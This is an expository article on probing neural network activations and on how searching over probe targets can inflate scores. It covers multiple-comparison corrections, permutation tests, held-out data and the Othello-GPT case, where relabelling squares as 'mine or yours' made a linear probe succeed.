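# Searching for the variable a neural network encodes without overfitting the probe results

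## Probes, targets and three ways a search can mislead

Probing is a method for finding what information a neural network holds internally. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the intermediate numbers it computes, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some variable from those numbers alone. The variable might be the grammatical category of a word, the position of a piece on a board or the speed of a ball in a video. If the probe does well on inputs it did not train on, the recorded numbers contain information about the variable. The method spread through language research in the second half of the 2010s, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count it among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

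A probe's target is the variable it has to predict. Researchers choose the target and how to describe it, and the result can depend on those choices. A probe may fail on one description of a situation and succeed on another that contains exactly the same information, so researchers often try several descriptions and keep the one that works. This sometimes uncovers how the network represents the situation, but it can also produce a good score that means very little.

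### From a sequence model to a score

Many of the networks in this literature are sequence models. A sequence model takes in a series of tokens, which may be words, moves in a game or instructions in a program, and predicts the next one. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes the tokens in layers. After each layer, every position in the sequence has its own list of numbers, called activations, which is often hundreds or thousands of numbers long.

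Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a transformer's activations tracked a robot through steps that the training text never showed. They trained the transformer on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Five pairs of grids came before each program and showed the world before and after the program ran, but not in between. Jin and Rinard averaged the activations over the layers, which left 1,024 numbers per step, and trained probes to predict the direction the robot faced, its position, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it.

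A linear probe makes its prediction with the formula

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W a table of weights, b a constant for each output, and ŷ the prediction. For a numerical target g does nothing, so the prediction is just a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For a target made of labels, g turns the sums into probabilities. The researcher fits W and b to examples with known answers, usually by least squares when the target is a number, and leaves the network itself frozen.

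Linear probes are restricted to weighted sums because a weighted sum can do little computing of its own, so its success is plausibly due mostly to what the activations already contain. The network's next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, so it could pick up the same information directly. Researchers often fit a nonlinear probe as well, typically a small neural network. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a large gap between the two probes' scores as a sign that the network encodes the variable nonlinearly. Jin and Rinard found such a gap. Averaged over their three variables, the linear probe scored 63.2 per cent, and nonlinear probes with one and two layers scored 79.1 and 82.3 per cent. But as Barez and colleagues point out, a more powerful probe may instead be working out the answer itself.

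For labels, the usual score is accuracy, the share of correct predictions, which needs comparing with what guessing would achieve. For numbers it is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value and ȳ the average of the true values. Perfect prediction gives 1. Always answering with the average gives 0, and a probe can do worse than that on new data, in which case R² goes negative.

New data matter because a probe with a thousand weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore fit the probe on a training set and score it on a separate test set. How they divide the examples also matters. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) probed networks that control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole, using 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. It used 80 per cent of the episodes for training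 and the rest for testing, and kept each episode whole. Neighbouring steps look almost alike, so splitting by single steps would have filled the test set with near-copies of the training examples.

### One heading, written in different ways

Suppose an agent moves around a grid world and always faces north, east, south or west. We can represent its heading as numbers in several ways, and each way is a parameterization of the heading.

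The most obvious is an angle θ, measured clockwise from north. Another is the pair cos θ and sin θ, which gives how far north and how far east the agent is pointing. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the network's activations contain this pair in linear form. A linear probe for cos θ and sin θ will then score an R² of 1. A probe for the angle will not, even though anyone who has the pair can work out the angle. Its best attempt, if all four headings are equally common, is 135 − 90 cos θ − 90 sin θ:

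| Heading | Angle θ | cos θ | sin θ | Best linear prediction of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0° | 1 | 0 | 45° |
| East | 90° | 0 | 1 | 45° |
| South | 180° | −1 | 0 | 225° |
| West | 270° | 0 | −1 | 225° |

The probe does not distinguish north from east, or south from west. Its R² is still 0.8, high enough that many people would report it. If the agent could face any direction, not just these four, R² would drop to about 0.61.

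Angles cause trouble where they wrap around. Headings of 359° and 1° are almost the same direction, but as numbers they differ by 358. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) describes how an ordinary regression treats this jump as a large real change and tries to fit it. The standard remedy is to replace the angle with its sine and cosine. *EDEN* (2025), a robot navigation system, represents the agent's orientation this way for this reason. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed the sine and cosine separately, recombined them into an angle, and measured the error the short way round the circle.

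A heading can also be relative to something. If the goal lies in direction φ, the agent may have more use for θ − φ, the angle between where it faces and where it wants to go. For a goal in a fixed direction this changes little, because

cos(θ − φ) = cos φ · cos θ + sin φ · sin θ

and with φ constant, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ. Statisticians use the same identity to fit cyclical data with ordinary linear regression, as in *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026). But let the goal's direction vary from moment to moment, and the weights would have to vary with it. A linear probe has only one set of weights. If the goal is equally likely to lie in any direction, whatever the agent's heading, then the best linear probe for cos(θ − φ) scores an R² of exactly 0. It scores 0 even when the activations also contain cos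 φ and sin φ, so that every ingredient of the answer is present. A network that encoded the relative heading instead would produce the opposite result, a perfect score for the relative heading and nothing for the compass heading.

### Why researchers search

In a real network, we don't know in advance which case applies. Position can be defined in as many ways as heading. Jin and Rinard wrote the robot's position as an offset from its starting square rather than as coordinates on the grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies the language model GPT-OSS-20B solving grid mazes. Its probe instead receives the activations together with the coordinates of one cell, and predicts whether that cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

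A poor choice can hide information that is fully present. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by passing the true state of the cart and pole through a fixed, invertible nonlinear function. A linear probe recovered the state poorly from the output, while a nonlinear probe reached an R² of 1.

Trained networks can also represent something differently from how a person would first describe it. A physics textbook would describe a rolling ball's motion by its horizontal and vertical velocities. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed large video networks for both these velocities and the ball's speed and direction. Speed was readable from the early layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network. The horizontal and vertical velocities blur this difference because each mixes speed with direction.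 Both descriptions are readable by the middle layers, so a single score there would not have favoured either. Joseph and colleagues preferred speed and direction because of the pattern across layers.

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one model trained on paths through a grid, a linear probe recovered the coordinates of each location with an R² of about 0.93. Another model, with different training, had almost identical activations for locations that mirror each other across the grid's central axis, so no probe could predict well which side of the axis a location is on. Distance from the axis would be a more promising target, but few people would think of it before seeing the mirroring.

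Sometimes a researcher has only indirect evidence that a network encodes something. In the robot navigation system of *LCLA* (2026), a linear probe recovered the goal's relative position with an R² of 1.000 from the internal state of a teacher model that had privileged information. The same probe scored close to zero on the state that a second model predicts from camera images. Yet when the same frozen controller was given each state, the steering directions agreed 84.3 per cent of the time. The second state evidently contains information useful for steering, but linearly encoded relative coordinates don't describe it correctly.

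The next step is a target search, in which researchers try several targets or parameterizations and report the one that probes best. The best-known success involved a model trained on the board game Othello, where a single change of target turned a failing linear probe into an excellent one.

### Decoded is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that a variable can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step, as Barez and colleagues note, and later layers might never use it.

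To test for use, researchers intervene. They change the activations and watch the output. One method takes the direction w that a probe has found and removes it from the activations:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Here h·w is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of h and w, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. After the subtraction, that probe gives the same output for every input. If the network's behaviour changes as predicted, and removing a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the direction probably mattered to that behaviour.

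Such tests often find one property without the other. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a test of a probe that tells true statements from false ones in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The test split the activations into features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's answers. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only on probe weight flipped 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random features. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a wider gap between decodability and influence in a network that solves Sudokus and mazes. Many variables of the puzzles were linearly decodable, but deleting them often did about as much harm as deleting something at random.

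Probes can also find little of the information a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions with ones from another image flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

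A positive result from an intervention is easier to interpret than a negative one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed a direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B. Accuracy on navigation puzzles in plain text fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. This is hard to explain unless the model uses the direction for navigation. If accuracy had not changed, the model might still have been using the information in that direction, because a network can hold a second copy elsewhere.

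### Three errors

A target search can produce a high but misleading score in at least three distinct ways.

One way a search can mislead is by selecting on noise. Every score from a limited test set includes some luck, and the top-scoring target in a long list has probably had more luck than most. A researcher who tries sixty ways of writing the heading on a few hundred test steps may pick a winner that does no better than many of the others on the next few hundred. The same problem affects any choice a researcher makes by looking at scores. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) makes this criticism of an earlier probe for detecting whether a language model had seen test questions during training, because its creators picked the layer on validation data and reported the result without correcting for the search.

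Another error is to settle on a target that would succeed on almost any network. The score is then real and will repeat on fresh data, but it has little to do with what this network learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed pairs of random numbers through fixed random functions and then through a network that had received no training at all. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the original numbers almost perfectly. (A related worry is that the probe itself does the learning, and researchers check for that with control tasks, which use random labels.)

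The remaining error is the correlated stand-in, a target that varies with the variable the network uses but is not that variable. If the goal in the grid world always lies to the north, "facing north" and "facing the goal" are true in exactly the same examples, so a probe for one will succeed on a network that tracks only the other. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category may be detecting the word itself, which largely determines the category. Braun describes a similar problem in several test collections for detecting memorised text, which put older documents in one group and newer ones in the other. A probe can separate these groups by topic and style, with no memorisation involved. More documents from the same collections would not expose the mistake, because both explanations would fit all of them.

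## The dead salmon: what trying many targets does to error rates

The best-known demonstration of selecting on noise is a brain-imaging study of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned the fish while showing it photographs of people in social situations, separated by periods of rest, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They divided the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels and tested 8,064 of them for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tries. Sixteen voxels passed, and several of them formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

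With 8,064 tests at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, chance alone produces about eight false positives on average. Sixteen would not be unusual, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives come in clumps. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at a much looser threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights and no training. The experimenters passed 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then computed each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlated every component with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation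 of about 0.11 is enough to reach that threshold, although it explains little more than 1 per cent of the variance. The experimenters deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they did not expect these correlations to remain significant if they had.

Both studies searched many places in a brain or a network for one variable, whereas a target search tries many variables at one place. The arithmetic is the same, and researchers often do both searches at once. For example, trying thirty ways of writing an agent's heading in each of twelve layers gives 360 scores.

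### How quickly false positives accumulate

Suppose that K targets have nothing to do with the activations, and that a statistical test wrongly passes each of them 5 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all K targets fail, as they should, is 0.95 multiplied by itself K times. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − 0.95^K

Statisticians call this the familywise error rate. It is 64 per cent for 20 targets and 99.4 per cent for 100.

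Many brain researchers tried to deal with this by choosing a stricter threshold, such as 0.001, and ignoring very small clusters. Bennett and colleagues argue in the journal article that followed the salmon poster that this is no real protection. A full human scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would still pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance. They cite a simulation in which random noise produced "active" clusters almost every time, with a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum cluster of ten voxels. The right threshold depends on the number of tests, so a fixed one can't suit both ten targets and ten thousand.

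Every major software package already included proper corrections at the time. Bennett and colleagues checked the 2008 volumes of five journals and found that 347 of 490 relevant studies (71 per cent) had used one. At one conference poster session, the figure was 9 out of 42.

### How much luck is in the winning score

The familywise error rate is the risk of finding something where there is nothing. A researcher who reports the best of many scores also needs to know the selection inflation, which is how much that score overstates what the same target would score on fresh data. Selection inflation affects good targets as well as useless ones, but it is easy to calculate when the targets are useless.

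Take a yes/no target that is "yes" half the time and has no connection to the activations. A probe for it has a true accuracy of 50 per cent. On n independent test cases, the measured accuracy scatters around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 / n)

which is 1.58 percentage points for 1,000 cases. Now take 100 such targets, all independent of one another. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the middle. So the best target has an expected accuracy of 50 + 2.51 × 1.58, or about 54 per cent. With 100,000 test cases the standard deviation is ten times smaller, and the best target averages about 50.4 per cent.

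| Independent test cases | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 54% | 57% | 59% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 54% | 55% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.5% | 50.8% |

The number of test cases matters much more than the number of targets. The average maximum of K independent normal draws is at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations above the mean, and this bound grows very slowly with K.

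Other scores behave in the same way. Many probing studies report the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An uninformative probe has an AUC of 0.5 on average, and Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the variance around it as

(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 50 of each, the standard deviation is 0.058. A single probe with an AUC of 0.55 on a hundred sentences is then well within the range of chance, and the best of 20 useless probes would average about 0.61.

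Real candidates are rarely independent. Two ways of writing a heading, for example, are usually right and wrong on many of the same steps. Biau (2026) shows in *The Random Analyst* that if every pair of candidates has errors with correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). Noise that the candidates share moves all their scores together, so picking the best one doesn't turn that noise into inflation. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 useless targets on 1,000 cases would average 52 per cent instead of 54.

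There is also a worst-case limit that needs no assumption about how the targets are related. For one target chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than ε to exp(−2nε²). For K targets, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most K times as large. Setting K·exp(−2nε²) equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives

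ε = √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With a risk of 5 per cent and 1,000 cases, ε is 3.9 percentage points for one target, 6.2 for 100 and 9.2 for a million. If the best of 100 targets reaches only 54 per cent accuracy, or beats the runner-up by a point, selection on noise could plausibly explain the result, but it could not plausibly explain an accuracy of 90 per cent.

In practice, small leads are the least reliable. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) studied how developers update a prediction model when they compare many candidate changes on validation data and adopt the best if it beats the current model. In five collections of tasks, between 12.5 and 25.6 per cent of the adopted changes brought no improvement on separate data. That share was 38 to 64 per cent among changes that had appeared to gain half a point or less, and at most 4 per cent among those that had appeared to gain more than two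 points.

### Counting the test cases

These formulas assume that the n test cases are independent, and in probing they usually aren't. A test set may contain 20,000 moves, steps or words, but they come from a much smaller number of games, episodes or documents. If a probe gets one step of an episode wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with a quantity called the design effect. Suppose N test steps come in episodes of m steps each, and let ρ be the correlation between the probe's successes on two steps of the same episode. The variance of the overall accuracy is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent steps. The test set is worth only

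N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases.

In their cart-and-pole experiments, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept 200 episodes of 100 steps for testing, or 20,000 steps in all. These would be equivalent to about 1,835 independent cases if ρ were 0.1, and 396 if it were 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, the best of 100 useless yes/no targets would average 56.3 per cent, but someone who treated all 20,000 steps as independent would expect 50.9. If ρ is 1, the test set is equivalent to only 200 cases, one per episode. This can happen when a target, such as the corner of the grid that holds the goal, stays the same throughout an episode.

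Splitting by whole episodes doesn't change this, because the steps within the test set still depend on one another. A simple, cautious fix is to average the score within each episode and use the number of episodes as n.

### Searches that leave no list

K is often unknown, even to the person who did the search. A researcher might plan a single probe for an agent's heading and get a mediocre result. A plot shows large errors near north, where the angle wraps around, so the researcher switches to predicting the sine and cosine. Another plot shows that the probe does badly while the agent stands still, so the researcher drops those steps. Layer 7 looks best, so the paper reports one probe, on layer 7, with one score.

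The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described this situation in a 2013 manuscript, *The garden of forking paths*. They argued that even a single analysis has a multiple-comparisons problem if the researcher would have made different choices with different data. The analyses not chosen act as extra tests, even though no one ran or counted them. Biau describes this as using the data twice, to choose the analysis and to produce its result. Writing down the selection rule in advance doesn't prevent this double use if the rule depends on the data.

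Ten yes/no decisions, such as whether to drop stationary steps or whether to measure heading relative to the goal, allow 1,024 versions of an analysis, but most of these versions are similar. In Biau's model, each decision adds its own bit of noise to the score, and the best of the 1,024 versions scores about 2.5 standard errors too high. The best of 100 independent targets would be inflated by the same amount.

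Bennett and colleagues report that some brain researchers corrected certain comparisons and not others, depending on how each had come out.

The choices may still be sound. For example, there is a good reason to replace an angle with its sine and cosine, and the researcher could have given it before seeing any data. But the score on the data that prompted the change is not a fair estimate of how well the probe predicts the new target.

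### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, is to divide the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. With 20 targets and an overall rate of 5 per cent, a target passes only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower. Even if the network encodes none of the 20 targets, the chance that any of them passes is at most 20 × 0.0025, or 5 per cent. This limit holds however the targets are related to each other.

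Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and sometimes accepts more targets. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. If five targets have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, Bonferroni compares each with 0.01 and accepts only the first. Holm compares the first three with 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, and accepts the first two. The choice doesn't matter to a researcher who reports only the best target, because both procedures compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/K.

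Corrections also cause researchers to miss real effects. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 54 per cent on a balanced yes/no target and the test set has 1,000 independent cases. Tested on its own, the probe needs to score about 52.6 per cent to pass, which it does about 81 per cent of the time. As one of 100 targets under Bonferroni, it needs about 55.2 per cent and passes only 22 per cent of the time. Hai and Li warn against treating such a failure as evidence that the information is absent when the test was too weak to find it. With 10,000 cases, the same probe would pass almost every time.

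Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the targets are closely related, because it treats forty near-identical versions of a heading as forty separate chances. A permutation test avoids this by measuring how well the whole search does when there is nothing to find:

1. Run the full search and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the target values among the examples, so that each set of activations comes with another example's values. All the targets of an example move together, which keeps the relations between them intact. If steps come in episodes, shuffle whole episodes.
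3. Fit all the probes again, repeat the search, and record the best score.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled searches that matched or beat the real one) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this formula for a single analysis. Applying it to the maximum score extends the protection against false positives to the whole search. Bennett and colleagues list permutation among the usual ways to control familywise error in brain imaging. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with twenty shuffles and 0.0099 with a hundred.

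The maximum score is only useful if scores are comparable across targets. If a target is "no" 90 per cent of the time, a probe that always answers "no" gets 90 per cent accuracy, and that target would have the highest score in every shuffled search. Researchers can avoid this by converting each target's score to its own p-value and recording the smallest.

A low p-value from this test shows that at least one target is decodable, which is often unsurprising in a trained network. In a target search, it is usually more interesting to know whether the winner is better than the next candidate. Shuffled labels don't help with this, because both candidates beat them easily. A method in *BRIDGE* fits this question better. It splits the data into three parts, chooses a candidate on two of them and tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts the change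 only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. The share of accepted changes that brought no improvement fell to 1.7 per cent or less in every collection. If the three rounds pick three different winners in a target search, that is a good reason not to put much weight on any of them.

### A sealed test set

The most direct remedy is to set some data aside before the search begins and score only the winning target on it. The luck that helped the winner during the search doesn't carry over to the held-out data, so the new score isn't inflated by selection. This holds however many targets were searched, even if nobody counted them, so a sealed test set is also the best protection against forking paths.

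Mahato and Dhungana (2026), in *ProxyGuard*, simulated the difference this makes. They studied the choice of a substitute dataset (for instance, an artificial one in place of confidential records), not probing. In each of 5,000 trials, they generated 20 candidate datasets, all inadequate by design, and picked the one with the smallest p-value.

| Procedure | Trials that approved an inadequate dataset |
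|---|---|
| Pick the best, test it on the same data | 43.5% |
| Pick the best, test it once on fresh data | 3.1% |
| Test all 20 on the original data with Holm's procedure | 2.4% |

The first two figures fit the formula for the familywise error rate. If each of 20 independent candidates has a 3.1 per cent chance of passing a fair test, at least one will pass about 46 per cent of the time. In a separate simulation, Mahato and Dhungana had an imaginary researcher skip statistical testing and only check whether the measured figures met the requirements. That researcher approved an inadequate dataset in all 5,000 trials.

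A sealed test set stops being an independent check once its results influence the choice of target. Suppose the best-scoring target does badly on it, and the researcher adjusts the target's definition and tries again. After twenty such rounds, twenty targets have competed on the same test set. This can be worse than testing twenty targets chosen in advance, because each new target may build on what the earlier results revealed. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes ways to answer repeated questions from a held-out set while limiting how much each answer reveals. Without such a method, every new round of changes needs new data, which probing researchers can often get by running the network on new inputs.

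### Searches that agree and are still wrong

Biau shows that agreement between two independent teams, which normally makes scientists trust a result more, can mislead when each team does its own search. Suppose two teams each try the same 100 useless targets on their own 1,000 test cases. Both will report a best accuracy of about 54 per cent, but the chance that they name the same target is only 1 in 100. Their figures will even agree more closely than if both had measured a single target fixed in advance, because the highest of 100 scores varies by only about 0.7 percentage points between searches, compared with 1.6 points for a single target's score.

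Biau's main example is more extreme. Each of 2,981 candidate analyses estimates a quantity whose true value is 0, using 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1. Each analysis is unbiased, but the largest estimate averages 0.354, with a standard deviation of 0.033, a third of that for an analysis chosen beforehand. If many teams each reported their largest estimate, the average of their reports would converge on 0.354 instead of 0. The result is much the same if an analyst tries the candidates in order and stops at the first estimate above a chosen threshold.

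Collecting more data usually fixes this. In Biau's model with independent candidates, the error persists as the sample grows only if the number of candidates grows exponentially with it. The example has 2,981 candidates for 100 observations, and it would need almost nine million for the error to persist at 200. The search also has to favour one direction, because if the analysts picked the most extreme estimate of either sign, half of the pairs of teams would contradict each other, which would at least alert them. A probe search meets this second condition because it always favours the higher score. A person with a short list of targets and thousands of independent test cases is far from meeting the first, but an automated search through millions of formulas, tested on a few hundred episodes, may come much closer.

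A second team should therefore test only the target that the first team's search selected, rather than repeat the search. If the first team reported that the network encodes heading relative to the goal, the second should probe only for that target, using new data.

### What no correction removes

All these methods deal with luck in a limited sample, but they don't help with a score that is real but uninformative. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports an ordinary probe on the untrained BERT's activations, which predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance on sentences it had not trained on. The individual words of a review reveal much about its tone, and random layers can pass some of that information along. Comparing the probe's score with scores from untrained networks, rather than with chance, exposes this problem.

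Shuffles and a sealed test set also can't show whether the network encodes the target or something correlated with it. If the goal is always to the north, probes for "facing north" and "facing the goal" get identical scores in the search, in every shuffle and on the sealed test set, and both p-values shrink towards zero as the data grow. To tell the two targets apart, a researcher needs episodes in which the goal is in another direction.

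## A model trained on Othello: one change of target

Two players play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns over the enclosed discs, which changes their colour. A move that encloses nothing is illegal. A disc can change colour many times in a game, often because of a move several squares away.

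Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network has eight layers and 512 activations per move. It received only the list of squares played so far, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second copy, trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves (a quarter of all possible games), still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on unseen games.

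Knowing what is on the board helps in working out which moves are legal, so Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in the model's activations.

### Black, white or empty

Their target labeled each square black, white or empty. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on every layer, and did the same on an untrained copy of the network. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the eight layers.

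| Probe for black, white or empty | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4–23.1% | 26.7–28.9% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7–11.3% | 25.4–26.4% |

Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47 per cent. The linear probes did better than that, but only slightly better than linear probes on the untrained network. The nonlinear probes were almost perfect in the later layers, and only on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. (They split the data by single positions, not by whole games, which can flatter a probe. But it would have flattered the probes on the untrained network too.)

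They also showed that the network uses this information. They took a position, chose a disc to turn over, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's top N predictions, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach.

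These results left two possibilities open. The network might encode the board nonlinearly, or it might linearly encode something simpler, from which the nonlinear probe computed the colours.

### From one neuron to a new target

Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, gives an unusually full account of how he found the simpler variable. He expected one to exist because he thought networks generally represent features as directions in their activations. But he started by looking for the parts of the network that compute whether a particular move is legal, rather than by trying other probe targets.

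Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version that differed only in the last move. This changed one square, C0 in his numbering, from a legal next move to an illegal one. He then used activation patching, copying individual activations from the first run into the second to see which would restore the network's original score for C0. A single neuron in layer 5 restored 75 per cent of that score.

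To find out what this neuron responds to, Nanda collected the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, in which it was most active. He averaged the boards in three ways:

- whether each square was occupied;
- whether it held a black or a white disc;
- whether it held a disc of the player about to move or of the opponent.

Only the ownership version gave a clear pattern. The neuron was active when D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the mover's. C0, D1 and E2 are consecutive squares on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move if it is empty. A few other neurons also made sense in terms of ownership but not colour.

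Nanda doesn't remember exactly how he thought of ownership. He had noticed that the neuron was active on alternate moves, but on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. He had also seen that some attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier moves, picked out every other move.

He then guessed that linear probes had failed because the players take turns. Relabelling the discs seemed like more work, so he kept the labels black, white and empty and trained separate linear probes on odd moves, when black is to play, and on even moves. Both were nearly perfect. The odd-move probe also worked fairly well on even moves once he swapped its black and white answers, but less accurately in the corners. The weights of the two probes were almost exact negatives of each other.

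In the write-up, Nanda reports three ways of summarising the board, only two of which concern the colour of the discs, and one new idea for a probe. He also chose to probe layer 6, because it seemed late enough, and to leave out the first and last five moves of each game, because the activations behaved strangely there. But he didn't try a long list of targets and keep the one with the best score.

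### Why the linear probe failed on colour

The odd and even results follow from a short calculation. For a square with a disc on it, let

- c be the disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white;
- p be whose turn it is, +1 for black and −1 for white;
- m be the disc's owner, +1 for the player about to move and −1 for the opponent.

Then c = m·p, as the table shows.

| To move (p) | Owner (m) | Colour (c) |
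|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Player to move (+1) | Black (+1) |
| Black (+1) | Opponent (−1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Player to move (+1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Opponent (−1) | Black (+1) |

Suppose the activations contain m and p in linear form but not their product, the colour c = mp. A linear probe for colour can then compute only a + b·m + d·p, where a, b and d are constants. If the four rows are equally common, m and p are independent and each averages zero. The average of c·m is the average of m²p = p, and the average of c·p is the average of mp² = m, so both are zero. Colour is therefore uncorrelated with m and with p, and least squares sets all three constants to zero, giving an R² of 0. Logistic regression, the usual method for labels, gives every disc a 50 per cent chance of being black.

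On odd moves, however, p is always 1 and c = m. On even moves, p is always −1 and c = −m. A linear probe trained on either set alone therefore succeeds, but the two sets need opposite weights, as Nanda found. When he pooled the moves, the opposite weights cancelled out. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by p, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probes did something like this.

The calculation also roughly predicts the linear probes' error rate. About 53 per cent of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data, and a linear probe can easily detect them because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the remaining 47 per cent, giving an error rate of 23.5 per cent. The linear probes' actual error rates were between 20.4 and 23.1 per cent.

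A linear probe should do slightly better than guessing, because m isn't perfectly balanced. The opponent of the player about to move has just captured discs, and so tends to own slightly more of the board. If the opponent owned 55 per cent of the discs, a linear probe could always answer with the opponent's colour and be wrong on only 45 per cent of them, which would lower the overall error rate to about 21 per cent.

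### Mine, yours or empty

In the follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, so they could train one linear probe per layer on all moves together. They used the network that Li and colleagues had released, training the probes on up to 3.5 million games and testing them on 1,000 others. The table shows the probes' accuracies, with layers numbered from 0 as in the paper.

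| Layer | Black/white/empty, linear probe | Black/white/empty, nonlinear probe | Mine/yours/empty, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 63.4% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 74.8% | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 6 | 74.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 74.4% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

The new labels raised the linear probe's accuracy from about 75 per cent to 99 per cent or more in the later layers. The linear probe then did slightly better than the nonlinear probe had done with the black and white labels.

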